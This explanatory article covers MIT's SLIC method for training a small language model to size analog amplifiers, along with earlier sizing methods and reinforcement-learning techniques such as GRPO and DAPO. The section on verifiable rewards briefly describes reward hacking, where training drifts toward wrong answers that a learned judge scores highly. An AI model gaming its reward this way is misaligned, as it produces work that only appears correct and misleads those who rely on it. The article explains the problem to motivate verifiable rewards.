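# SLIC: MIT's method for training a small language model to size analog circuits

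## Analog circuits and what it takes to size them

SLIC, short for Small LM Iterating on Circuits, is a method for training a small language model to choose the dimensions of the transistors in an amplifier. The model proposes changes to a circuit, reads the results from a circuit simulator, and tries again until the amplifier meets its targets or the attempts run out. The lead author is Yan Xu, a graduate student in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, and the senior author is Ruonan Han, an MIT professor in the same department. Their seven co-authors come from MIT, the chip maker Analog Devices and IBM Research. They posted the paper on 10 November 2026, and MIT announced it on 23 November. They are to present it at the 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, which takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris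 between 6 and 13 December.

Analog Devices, which employs two of the authors, was the main funder. The MIT Cadence Fellowship and the JLO/MACOM Endowment Fund also provided money, and IBM and two academic computing facilities supplied computing and storage.

Zewe (2026) wrote in MIT's announcement, *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster*, that a small model trained this way can design analog circuits "as well as or better than a frontier large language model". Han, quoted in the same article, was slightly more cautious, describing "almost the same results as flagship models". In the researchers' own tests, the small model did far better than one much larger model but slightly worse than another when both had enough attempts.

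*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested only one step of analog circuit design, and only on amplifiers. The model is given an amplifier whose components and connections are already fixed, and it chooses the component sizes. The benchmark has 41 such amplifiers, and each task sets four performance targets.

### Topology, sizing and layout

An analog integrated circuit represents information as continuously varying voltages and currents, so even a small error in a voltage affects the result. Digital circuits tolerate small voltage errors because their transistors act as switches and the circuit only has to distinguish two levels. Analog circuits clean up and convert sensor signals, regulate power, and drive the fast links that connect AI accelerators and radios to other components.

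Digital design has been largely automatic for decades. An engineer describes the circuit's function in a programming language, and software selects and arranges ready-made logic gates. Analog design has been harder to automate. In *Practical Aspects of Script-Based Analog Design Using Precomputed Lookup Tables*, Murmann attributes this to the intricate trade-offs and the vast number of possible designs, and adds that analog designers work largely in isolation and share little code.

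The designer first chooses the circuit's topology, meaning its components and how they connect. The designer then sizes the circuit by choosing the widths and lengths of the transistors, and the steady currents through them, so that the circuit meets its specifications. *Sample efficient evolutionary algorithm for analog circuit design* (Hakhamaneshi, 2019) describes engineers going through these two stages for each block of a larger system so that the blocks will work when combined. The last stage is layout, in which the designer draws the shapes that the factory will print in silicon and metal. The drawn wires add resistance and capacitance, so a circuit that met its specifications before layout may miss them afterwards.

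Researchers on automatic design usually treat the stages as separate problems. *AI-Driven IC Design*, Guven's survey of the field, lists topology synthesis, initial sizing and layout generation separately, and also covers the stages after a chip is manufactured. Xu's earlier slides with Lu and colleagues, *LLM Agent Assisted Workflow for Analog Circuit Design Data Collection* (2025), had both topology and sizing as the goal, while SLIC covers only sizing.

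### What width and length change

The transistors in these circuits are MOSFETs. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current that flows through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. The channel's length is the distance the current travels from source to drain, and its width is its breadth across that path. When the transistor is working as an amplifier, a textbook approximation for the current is

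I ≈ ½ · k · (W/L) · V²

where W and L are width and length, V is the amount by which the gate voltage exceeds the threshold at which the transistor turns on, and k depends on the manufacturing process. Doubling the width doubles the current at the same voltage, and doubling the length halves it.

Increasing either dimension makes the gate bigger and raises its capacitance, so more charge has to flow in or out whenever the voltage changes, which slows the circuit. A longer channel also makes the current depend less on the drain voltage. Engineers call this a higher output resistance, and it gives an amplifier much of its gain. The designer also sets the bias current, the steady current that flows when there is no signal. Often one reference source fixes this current, and the other transistors copy its current in proportion to their sizes.

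Each of these choices is simple, but a circuit in the SLIC benchmark has between 4 and 40 values to choose. In the main setting, lengths can range from 45 nanometres to 100 micrometres, and widths from 45 nanometres to 500 micrometres. Even with only ten options for each of twenty values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that simulated a billion of them every second would need over three thousand years to try them all.

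### Gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin

Gain is the ratio of the output signal's size to the input signal's. Engineers state it in decibels, which for voltages means twenty times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. A gain of 1 is 0 dB, 10 is 20 dB, and 1,000 is 60 dB. A negative figure means the circuit shrinks the signal.

Power is the supply voltage multiplied by the total current the circuit draws at rest. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which the gain stays close to its low-frequency value. By convention, it ends where the gain has dropped by 3 dB, to about 71 per cent of that value.

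Phase margin measures how far an amplifier with feedback is from oscillating. Engineers usually feed part of an amplifier's output back to its input, where it subtracts from the signal and cancels errors. But every stage of the amplifier delays the signal a little, and a fixed delay takes up a larger part of each cycle as the frequency rises. Once the delay reaches half a cycle, or 180 degrees, the feedback adds to the signal instead of subtracting from it. If the signal still comes round the loop at full strength at that frequency, the amplifier oscillates. The phase margin is how much of the 180 degrees is left at the frequency where the gain around the loop has fallen to one. In the two tasks that Xu and colleagues print in detail, it has to be between 30 and 90 degrees.

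Improving one of these figures tends to cost something in another, and a very simple amplifier is enough to show it. Take one transistor with the signal on its gate, a second transistor that supplies it with steady current, and a capacitance C at the output that stands for whatever the amplifier drives. A small change in gate voltage changes the current in proportion to a quantity called the transconductance, g. The changed current flows through the output resistance R and produces the output voltage. Ignoring its sign, the gain is therefore

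gain = g · R

and because the same resistance governs how quickly the capacitance charges,

bandwidth = 1 / (2π · R · C)

A larger R raises the gain and lowers the bandwidth by the same factor.

If the transistors carry 100 microamperes from a 1.2-volt supply, the amplifier uses 120 microwatts. At 15 siemens per ampere, the ratio Murmann offers as a reasonable first guess, g is 1.5 millisiemens. With R at 20 kilohms and C at 1 picofarad, the gain is 30, or 29.5 dB, and the bandwidth is about 8 megahertz. Doubling both the length and width of the two transistors leaves the current and g unchanged but roughly doubles R, so the gain rises to 60, or 35.6 dB, and the bandwidth drops to 4 megahertz. Doubling the widths again, along with the current, doubles g and halves R. This brings the bandwidth back to 8 megahertz and keeps the gain at 60, but it doubles the power to 240 microwatts. The actual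 bandwidth would be lower, because this calculation leaves out the capacitance that the larger transistors add.

If a gain of 60 is too little, the usual remedy is a second stage that amplifies the output of the first, and this is where phase margin starts to hurt. For a two-stage amplifier with feedback, the first-order textbook formula that Murmann quotes is

phase margin ≈ 90° − arctan(f₁/f₂)

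Here f₁ is the frequency at which the gain around the loop falls to one, and it rises with the transconductance of the first stage. The second stage begins to lag at f₂, which rises with that stage's transconductance. If f₁ is a third of f₂, the margin is about 72 degrees. Doubling the first stage's transconductance makes the amplifier faster but reduces the margin to 56 degrees, and doubling it again reduces the margin to 37. The designer can restore the margin by also strengthening the second stage, but that takes more current and therefore more power, which is one of the targets.

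### What a simulator returns

Formulas like these show which way a change will shift a circuit's performance, but they aren't accurate enough to finish a design. Murmann checked them on a two-stage amplifier in an older, 180-nanometre technology. The simple formula predicted a phase margin of 83.6 degrees, a more elaborate one predicted 77.0, and a circuit simulator gave 76.4.

A simulator such as the open-source ngspice or Cadence's Spectre uses a detailed mathematical model of each transistor and solves the equations of the whole circuit together. It first finds the operating point, which is the steady voltage at every connection and the steady current through every component when no signal is present. This gives the circuit's power consumption. It then calculates how the circuit responds to a very small signal at many frequencies, which gives the gain, bandwidth and phase margin. For some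 designs, the simulator fails to converge on a solution, and the designer gets no figures.

The operating point also shows which region each transistor is working in, which may be the most useful part of the output for anyone repairing a bad design. A transistor is in saturation when the voltage between its drain and source is high enough that the current depends mainly on the gate voltage. Transistors in an amplifier should normally be in this region. With too little voltage between drain and source, the transistor is in triode, where its current follows the drain voltage, as in a resistor, and it contributes little gain. If the gate voltage is below the threshold, only a small current flows, and the simulator labels the transistor as subthreshold or cut off.

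Xu and colleagues print a listing that contains both main cases. An input transistor has 698 millivolts across it, well above the 84 it needs to stay in saturation. A transistor that should act as a steady current source has only 5 millivolts across it and needs 367, so it is deep in triode.

Sizing is difficult partly because the transistors share the supply voltage. Several often sit in a stack between the 1.2-volt supply and ground, and each needs enough of the voltage. Widening one changes how the voltage divides across the stack, which can push another out of saturation even though its own size has not changed. Changing a single width can therefore shift all four performance figures.

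### Foundry models and public models

A simulation can only be as accurate as its transistor models, which depend on the factory. Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, with a length such as 65 nanometres, but transistors made at the same node in two different factories behave differently. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, therefore gives its customers a process design kit (PDK) containing the transistor models and design rules for one of its processes. PDKs are confidential, and most companies are not allowed to send them to an outside AI service.

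Academic researchers often work with predictive technology models (PTM) instead. These are public, simplified transistor models that represent a typical process at a given node. They leave out effects specific to one factory's process, so a circuit tuned on them may perform differently under the real kit. The permitted sizes can also differ. In the SLIC experiments, the public 65-nanometre models allowed channels as short as 45 nanometres, while the commercial 65-nanometre kit from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had a minimum of 60. Xu and colleagues trained their main language model entirely on PTM and used the TSMC kit only to test it.

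### Small, open and hosted language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It stores what it has learned in parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. SLIC starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill roughly 8 gigabytes, which is why the trained model can run on a laptop, as Zewe reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the large models in the comparison, has 763 billion parameters, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes at the same precision.

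Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run or retrain the model on their own machines. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the other large model in the comparison, is hosted, so users send their text to the provider's computers and receive an answer. A model with open weights can also be hosted, and one of DeepSeek's size usually has to be unless the user owns a lot of hardware. Xu and colleagues used both large models through paid online services. A chip company that did the same with a real design would send its circuit, and whatever the simulation results revealed about the foundry's transistors, to another company's computers.

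## Automatic sizing before SLIC: equations, search, neural networks and prompted language models

The first programs for automatic sizing followed the method designers used on paper. An expert derived a plan made up of equations linking a circuit's performance to its transistor sizes, and the program used it to calculate the sizes from the performance targets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-RL Circuit Designer*, note that such a plan took a long time to derive and needed constant maintenance as manufacturing technology changed.

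Geometric programming made the second half of this work systematic. It is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems in which every quantity is a product of powers of the variables, or a sum of such products with positive coefficients. Many first-order transistor formulas have this form. In the one-transistor amplifier described earlier, the transconductance is proportional to √(W·I/L) and the output resistance to L/I, where I is the current. Multiplying them gives

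gain = c · √(W · L / I)

for some constant c, and taking logarithms turns this into

log gain = log c + ½ log W + ½ log L − ½ log I

A minimum gain is now a linear limit on the logarithms of the width, length and current. Sums of these products, such as the total current through several branches, become convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the same logarithms. In a convex problem, any local optimum is also the best overall, so the solver either finds the best design that the equations allow or shows that no design can meet the targets.

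*AutoCkt* (Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues, 2020) calls these solvers quite efficient, but adds that the equations take time to create and that the approach suits only a few predefined circuits. The answer is also only as accurate as the equations, so a design that is optimal according to them can still miss its targets in simulation.

### Search with a simulator in the loop

Other methods skip the equations and simulate every candidate design. A genetic algorithm starts with a random population of designs, simulates them all, keeps the best, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. It works on any circuit the simulator can handle, and nobody has to analyse the circuit first.

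Search can require a large number of simulations. On a two-stage amplifier with public 45-nanometre transistor models, a genetic algorithm that Settaluri and colleagues ran for comparison needed 1,063 simulations to reach a target. If the target changed, the search had to start over. How much this matters depends on how long each simulation takes. For the two-stage amplifier, each took 25 milliseconds, so a thousand took less than half a minute. For another amplifier, simulated with the resistance and capacitance of its layout, each took 91 seconds, so a thousand would take more than a day.

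These searches also need a single number to rank designs. Researchers usually use a figure of merit, which scales gain, power and the other results to a common range and adds them with weights. A design with a high score can still miss a target, because a very good result on one measure can make up for a failure on another. In *KATO*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that the best-scoring design from a random search did not satisfy all its constraints. About 7 of 300 random designs met every constraint.

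### Bayesian optimization and TuRBO

Bayesian optimization reduces the number of simulations by choosing each one more carefully. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ADO-LLM*, set out the procedure for circuits in these steps:

1. Pick a few designs at random and simulate them.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model that predicts the figure of merit of any other design.
3. Use the model to choose the next design to try, and simulate it.
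4. Add the result to the data, fit the model again and return to step 3, until the simulations run out.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. It assumes that designs with similar sizes perform similarly, and it gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried design. The uncertainty grows with distance from the designs that the simulator has already evaluated.

Step 3 has to balance the two. One common rule adds the prediction to a multiple of the uncertainty and picks the design with the highest total. Suppose the model predicts a score of 3.0 ± 0.1 for one design and 2.8 ± 0.5 for another. With a multiple of one, the totals are 3.1 and 3.3, so the rule picks the second design, which looks slightly worse but might turn out much better. Another rule, expected improvement, calculates how much a design would improve on the best one so far, averaged over the range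 of scores the model predicts. Scores below the current best count as zero improvement.

This can work very well. Xing and colleagues tested a version called MACE, which proposes several trials at once, on a two-stage amplifier in a 180-nanometre process. Both MACE's design and a human expert's met the targets, but MACE's drew 128 microamperes and the expert's drew 275. Part of the saving came from exceeding the target for the product of gain and bandwidth by less. The target was 4 megahertz, and MACE's design reached 4.4 while the expert's reached 8.2.

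Bayesian optimization has trouble with long runs and with large circuits. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials makes fitting take eight times as long. Wang and colleagues therefore could not run Bayesian optimization for the 10,000 trials they gave other methods, and gave it the same running time instead. When a circuit has many sizes to choose, nearly every possible design is far from any that the simulator has evaluated, so the model's predictions are uncertain almost everywhere and give the search little guidance.

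Trust Region Bayesian Optimization (TuRBO), which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with this by choosing its trials inside a box around the best design so far. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures. If it becomes very small, the search restarts elsewhere. Trials inside a small box lie close together, so the model's predictions are more useful.

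A local search can also settle on a design that misses the targets. In *AutoSizer*, Yu, Torbunov and colleagues (2026) gave TuRBO and ordinary Bayesian optimization 300 simulations per attempt on a set of hard circuits. TuRBO reached its best design after 107 simulations on average, compared with 151 for the ordinary method, but it met the targets in 25 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent. They ran both methods with their own settings, and better tuning might have changed the ranking. TuRBO is also the numerical optimizer that Xu and colleagues compared with SLIC.

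### Neural networks that learn how to size

All of these searches start from scratch on every new task. Around 2020, several groups tried to carry experience from one task to the next with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, which these groups stored in a neural network.

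In AutoCkt, the network receives the circuit's current sizes, its simulated performance and the target. It then raises each size by one step, lowers it by one step or leaves it unchanged. The simulator evaluates the changed circuit, and the process repeats. Every attempt starts with each size in the middle of its permitted range. After each change, the circuit's score is lower the further it is from the target, with a bonus of 10 for reaching it. Settaluri and colleagues trained the network on only 50 randomly chosen targets.

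The researchers then gave AutoCkt 1,000 new targets for the same two-stage amplifier, which had about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of sizes, and allowed 30 simulations per target. AutoCkt reached 963 of them, using 27 simulations on average, while the genetic algorithm had needed 1,063. An untrained network that changed the sizes at random reached 38. Most of the targets AutoCkt missed called for very low current, and the researchers suspect that no design could meet them.

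The comparison leaves out training, which took on the order of 10,000 simulations. AutoCkt saves about a thousand simulations per target, so it takes roughly ten targets on the same circuit to offset the training. For an engineer who needs only one amplifier design, the genetic algorithm would use fewer simulations overall.

Settaluri and colleagues also trained a policy on fast simulations without layout, then used it without further training on simulations that included layout effects. For this experiment they used a different amplifier, in a 16-nanometre TSMC process, and software drew each layout by following a procedure that an expert had written. The policy met all 40 targets, taking 23 simulations on average, compared with 10 without layout. Layout effects changed the amplifier's performance, but apparently didn't change whether each size should be increased or decreased to meet a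 target.

AutoCkt still needed separate training for each of its three circuits, and most policies of this kind had the same limitation. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, with a group of them assigned to each adjustable size, so it can't handle a circuit with more transistors. Even if the numbers match, the third output might control an input transistor in one circuit and a current source in another, so what the network learned about that output is wrong for the new circuit.

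GCN-RL Circuit Designer got round this by treating the circuit as a graph, with components as points and wires as the links between them. The same small network processes every component, using its type and a few properties of its transistor model. Each component then combines its information with that of its neighbours. After seven rounds, every point has received information from the whole circuit, and the network proposes a width, a length and a multiplier for each transistor. To transfer the network between circuits, Wang and colleagues also had to change how they numbered the components, because their first scheme used a list as long as the number of components, which would have tied the network to circuits of one size.

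The method was trained from scratch on each of four circuits, with 10,000 simulations per circuit, and got the highest figure of merit on all four. It scored 0.79 on a voltage regulator. A designer with five years' experience scored 0.61 after six hours of work, and Bayesian optimization scored 0.45.

Transfer to another technology node worked well. Wang and colleagues trained the policy on a three-stage amplifier at 180 nanometres, then gave it 300 more simulations of the same circuit at 65 nanometres. It scored 1.20, while a policy without the earlier training scored 0.55. Transfer to another topology helped much less. A policy trained on a two-stage amplifier scored 0.78 on the three-stage one after 300 more simulations, against 0.63 with no transfer, and repeated runs varied by about 0.1. Full training on the three-stage amplifier had given 1.40. A version without the graph gained nothing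 from the earlier training.

### Transfer without a policy: KATO

Xing and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning suited circuit sizing. They argued that it requires too much simulation for a fairly simple optimization problem, that small teams may lack the resources for it, and that a trained policy might contain commercially sensitive design information that competitors could exploit. Their method, KATO, adds transfer learning to Bayesian optimization.

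KATO keeps the statistical model of an old circuit and trains two small neural networks around it. One converts the new circuit's sizes into inputs that the old model accepts, and the other converts the old model's predictions into predictions for the new circuit, so the two circuits can have different numbers of sizes. Because the old circuit may be misleading, KATO also fits a second model to the new circuit alone. It takes trial designs from both models and gives a growing share of the simulations to the model whose designs more often beat the best one so far.

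KATO started with 200 random simulations of each circuit. Transfer between two-stage and three-stage amplifiers made it 2.35 times as fast on average, measured by the number of simulations it needed to match its best result without transfer. Transfer between a 180-nanometre and a 40-nanometre process made it 2.52 times as fast. On the three-stage amplifier at 40 nanometres, transfer from the two-stage circuit also lowered the final current from 151 to 119 microamperes.

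These reductions are useful, but they apply to closely related amplifiers, and each new pair of circuits needs its own pair of converters. KATO also gives the engineer only a set of sizes, with no explanation of why they work.

### Language models that read the circuit

A language model doesn't have the problem of fixed inputs, because it takes the circuit as text. Simulators take a circuit as a netlist, a text file with a line for each component giving its connections and size. A netlist can have any number of lines. General language models have also been trained on some text about electronics. When Yin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the netlist of a two-stage amplifier, it identified the pair of input transistors and the transistors that act as their load.

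In 2024, researchers began to build on this by prompting, which means putting instructions, examples and simulation results into the model's input text without changing its parameters. *AnalogCoder*, by Lai, Lee and colleagues, uses prompting to design whole circuits. The model writes each circuit as Python code, because language models are trained on far more Python than netlists. Software then checks that the circuit has the required parts, can be simulated, has its transistors in the right regions and performs its function. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, with up to three attempts in total. Circuits that pass go into a library for use as parts of larger ones.

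GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 15 of 24 design tasks with the prompts and checks, and 20 once it could use the library. All five extra tasks were composite circuits, such as adders and integrators, that contain an amplifier. AnalogCoder finds a working topology, but Lai and colleagues left extensive sizing aside because they considered it well handled by existing methods. Their successor system, *AnalogCoder-Pro*, adds sizing and gives the model images of the simulated waveforms. *AaLLM* (2026) is a later prompted system that chooses both topology and sizes. One agent proposes component values, a second criticizes them and a third settles the disagreement.

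### Combining a language model with a numerical search

ADO-LLM, from 2024, combines a language model with Bayesian optimization to size a circuit. GPT-3.5 proposes five starting designs. In each later round, Bayesian optimization proposes four designs and the language model, given the five best so far, proposes one. The simulator evaluates all five new designs, and both methods use the results.

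Yin and colleagues tried this on a two-stage amplifier with 14 values to choose and five targets, in a commercial 90-nanometre process. The language model and Bayesian optimization together met every target after 105 simulations. After the same number of simulations, Bayesian optimization alone had reached a gain of only 27 dB, against a target of 60 dB. After 405, it met the gain target but used 66 microwatts, more than twice the limit of 30. The language model alone used 39 microwatts, which was closer to the limit but still above it.

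Much of the benefit came from the starting designs. Bayesian optimization reached a figure of merit of 2.20 after 105 simulations when it started from five designs suggested by GPT-3.5, compared with 1.89 when it started from five random ones. The 2.20 was also slightly higher than the random start had reached after 405 simulations. GPT-3.5 could draw on general knowledge of amplifiers to suggest designs, but it needed help with the specific circuit, so the researchers added their own notes to the prompt to keep it from misreading the circuit.

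LEDRO, which Kochar and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to narrow the permitted range of each size rather than to specify an exact design. TuRBO searches inside those ranges, and the model then uses the results to narrow the ranges again.

### EEsizer: a language model on its own

*EEsizer* (Liu and Chitnis, 2025) uses no numerical optimizer. It gives the language model a netlist and a list of targets, and each prompt takes the model through four steps: check each transistor's operating region, find the targets the circuit misses, compare the latest design with earlier ones, and propose new sizes with a reason for each change. The simulator ngspice then evaluates the new netlist.

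The language model's reasons are fairly easy to follow. In one printed response, it identifies two transistors as below threshold because their gates are at only 0.45 volts, and it raises that voltage to 0.70. It then suggests lengthening certain transistors to increase their output resistance. An engineer can check explanations like these, which a Gaussian process doesn't provide.

On six small circuits, OpenAI's o3, one of the leading reasoning models of 2025, met the targets in every attempt. A 20-transistor amplifier with ten performance targets was much harder. With public 90-nanometre transistor models and a limit of 25 rounds, o3 succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts across three sets of targets, and the two other language models that Liu and Chitnis tried at this node never succeeded. More rounds would not necessarily have helped, because a language model could alternate between two designs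 or keep returning to the same region of the design space. The best models were also too slow and expensive to run for many trials.

### AutoSizer and a common benchmark

AutoSizer, which Yu and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a language model to manage the search. The model first reads the netlist and decides which sizes matter most and what ranges to allow. For an amplifier with four adjustable widths, it fixed one and reduced the number of options for the others, which cut the combinations from 6,561 to 80. The model then picks a numerical method for each stage, such as random sampling, a genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimization. If progress stops, it reviews the results and changes the ranges. In one review, a particular width was at the bottom of its range in all ten of the best designs, so the model recommended extending that range downwards.

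To test it, Yu and colleagues built AMS-SizingBench, a set of 24 circuits in SKY130, an open 130-nanometre process. The set includes oscillators, voltage references and regulators as well as amplifiers. They rebuilt the earlier language-model methods with the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed every method 300 simulations per attempt. The table gives the share of attempts that met the targets.

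| Method | Easy circuits | Medium circuits | Hard circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 93.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Bayesian optimization | 80.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| TuRBO | 39.8% | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| ADO-LLM | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| LEDRO | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| EEsizer | 100% | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| AutoSizer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a language model helped most clearly in LEDRO, which uses TuRBO for its search and succeeded on the hard circuits more than three times as often as TuRBO alone. It did not always help, though. ADO-LLM did worse on the hard circuits than plain Bayesian optimization, despite its good results in the original tests. The figures for the older systems come from a competing team's versions of them, so small differences between the rows probably mean little. Because AutoSizer's score is perfect, the benchmark cannot show that a later method succeeds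 more often, although it can still be used to compare speed and figures of merit.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of AutoSizer on five of the circuits. Its success rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent without the reviews, and also to 50 per cent with Bayesian optimization as the only search method. The rate was 73 per cent when the model narrowed the ranges without first analysing the circuit, compared with 87 per cent when it did no initial narrowing. A wrong guess about which sizes matter can exclude good designs from the search.

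### What prompting left unsolved

Unlike the searches and trained policies, prompted models used knowledge of circuits from the first trial and could explain their choices. But sizing circuits doesn't change their weights. After hundreds of simulations on one amplifier, a model approaches the next one the same way unless someone saves the earlier results and adds them to the prompt. AnalogCoder does this with a library of finished circuits, but these don't show the model how to repair a bad one.

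The prompts also require a lot of human work. In slides that predate SLIC, Xu (2025) objected that AnalogCoder relied on hand-written checking rules for particular kinds of circuit, and that hand-built knowledge bases and custom guidance for each design are hard to scale.

Most of these systems also depended on hosted models. Yin and colleagues listed ChatGPT's cost and lack of transparency among their method's limitations. For a chip company, confidentiality is the larger obstacle. An engineer could keep the data in-house by running the same prompts on a small local model, but EEsizer's results suggest that weaker models fail first as circuits get harder.

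One response was to train a language model on analog circuits. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built AnalogSeeker, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai. They collected 20 textbooks, from basic circuit theory to advanced chip design, and split them into small topics. Language-model agents then turned each topic into questions with worked reasoning and answers, totaling about 113 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The team used this dataset to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the answers.

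The trained model got 84.6 per cent of questions right on a text-only test of analog knowledge, up from 68.9 per cent before training. Training on the raw textbook text as well added little. AnalogSeeker is only partly open. For copyright reasons, Chen and colleagues do not distribute the textbook text, and they share the question-and-answer data only with academic researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

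A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can size a circuit. Chen and colleagues' model did complete an amplifier design task in an existing framework called Atelier, but according to Liu and Chitnis, Atelier leaves the sizing to an evolutionary search. The model's training material came from books, so it didn't include simulator results for width changes the model had made. Other groups had begun training language models on such results in 2024.

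## Training language models on simulator results, 2024 to early 2026

*CIRCUITSYNTH* (Vijayaraghavan, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early effort of this kind, used a dataset of valid and invalid circuits to get language models to generate valid topologies. It had one phase for generating a circuit and another for refining it. In 2025, three of the same researchers followed it with AUTOCIRCUIT-RL, which, according to Xu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to generate topologies.

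The methods for training a language model to size circuits came mostly from mathematics and programming.

### Rewards that software can check

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, as Chen and colleagues did with questions from textbooks. SFT needs a good answer to every training question. Reinforcement learning, the approach behind AutoCkt, needs only a way to score the model's own answers.

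*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to mathematics problems, using a second neural network, trained as a judge, to score the answers. A learned judge makes mistakes, and training can drift towards wrong answers that it scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. A match scored 1 and anything else −1. They had a language model rewrite problems to have whole-number answers, which software can compare easily. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6, so the rewrite gave the form k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19. For code, the usual check is to run the program on test cases. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

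A model usually answers a mathematics problem in one turn. By 2025, researchers were also using RLVR for tasks with several turns, such as answering a question using a search engine. In each turn, the model takes an action and receives a result that it can use in the next turn. A complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

Xu and colleagues point out that circuit sizing suits this kind of training. Engineers already work in rounds, and a simulator can check the design after every round as well as at the end.

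### GRPO and its formula

Shao and colleagues introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward r. The advantage of answer i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, which makes the standard deviation √0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing by this gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

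Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is greater when the advantage is larger in size. A limit, commonly 20 per cent, keeps one update from changing the probabilities too much. For example, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.010, raising it above 0.012 does not improve the training objective any further.

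Only the relative positions of the rewards matter. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same four advantages. It also makes no difference whether a wrong answer scores −1, as in DAPO, or 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). This is useful for circuits, because a model's early designs may all be bad, but it can still learn which are less bad. The drawback is that trivial differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce practically the same advantages.

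An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), predicts the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and raised their seven-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

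Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used a version of GRPO, but without a general language model, in *FD-MAGRPO* to size low-dropout regulators, which hold a supply voltage steady. Several agents share the work, with a grouping based on circuit function, and as in ordinary GRPO, no second network predicts rewards. Jiang and colleagues report faster convergence and better circuits than with conventional methods. Xu and colleagues class this work with AutoCkt and similar methods.

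### When every answer gets the same reward

If all four answers in a group get 0.5, each one's difference from the mean is zero. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages are zero. The model learns nothing from the group, and the computing used to write and check the answers is wasted.

This happens often when answers are graded only as right or wrong. The *DAPO* experiments used 16 answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong in 44 per cent of groups. If it solves the problem 1 per cent of the time, the figure is 85 per cent. Problems that the model always gets right are just as useless for training, and their number grows as the model improves.

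DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling. The model answers each problem in a batch several times, and the software discards any problem whose answers are all right or all wrong. It replaces these with new problems until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested their changes on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. Four changes raised the score to 42 per cent, and adding a fifth, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the other four changes, and its effect alone might have been larger or smaller. The extra sampling had little effect on total training time because the model needed fewer training steps.

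Discarding a group of answers doesn't help the model solve that problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed number of answers per problem, the hardest problems are the most likely to be discarded, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. It instead adapts the sampling to each problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but gives more weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems.

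Rewards for circuits usually take many different values, so ties are less common than in mathematics. Ties still occur when every design in a group fails in the same way, for example when the simulator can't find a solution for any of them.

### One score for several turns

The simplest way to use GRPO in a task with several turns is to give each rollout a single reward and apply the rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote. This method doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones in the same rollout.

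Suppose two rollouts start from the same amplifier, which scores 0.5. In the first, the model makes a change that lowers the score to 0.2, then repairs the design and reaches 0.9. In the second, it makes a change that raises the score to 0.8, then spoils the design and ends at 0.3. The rewards are the final scores, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the bad first change more likely and the good one less likely.

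With enough rollouts, these errors tend to average out, because good changes lead to success more often than bad ones. But every extra rollout needs more simulations, and having more turns makes it harder to tell which ones mattered.

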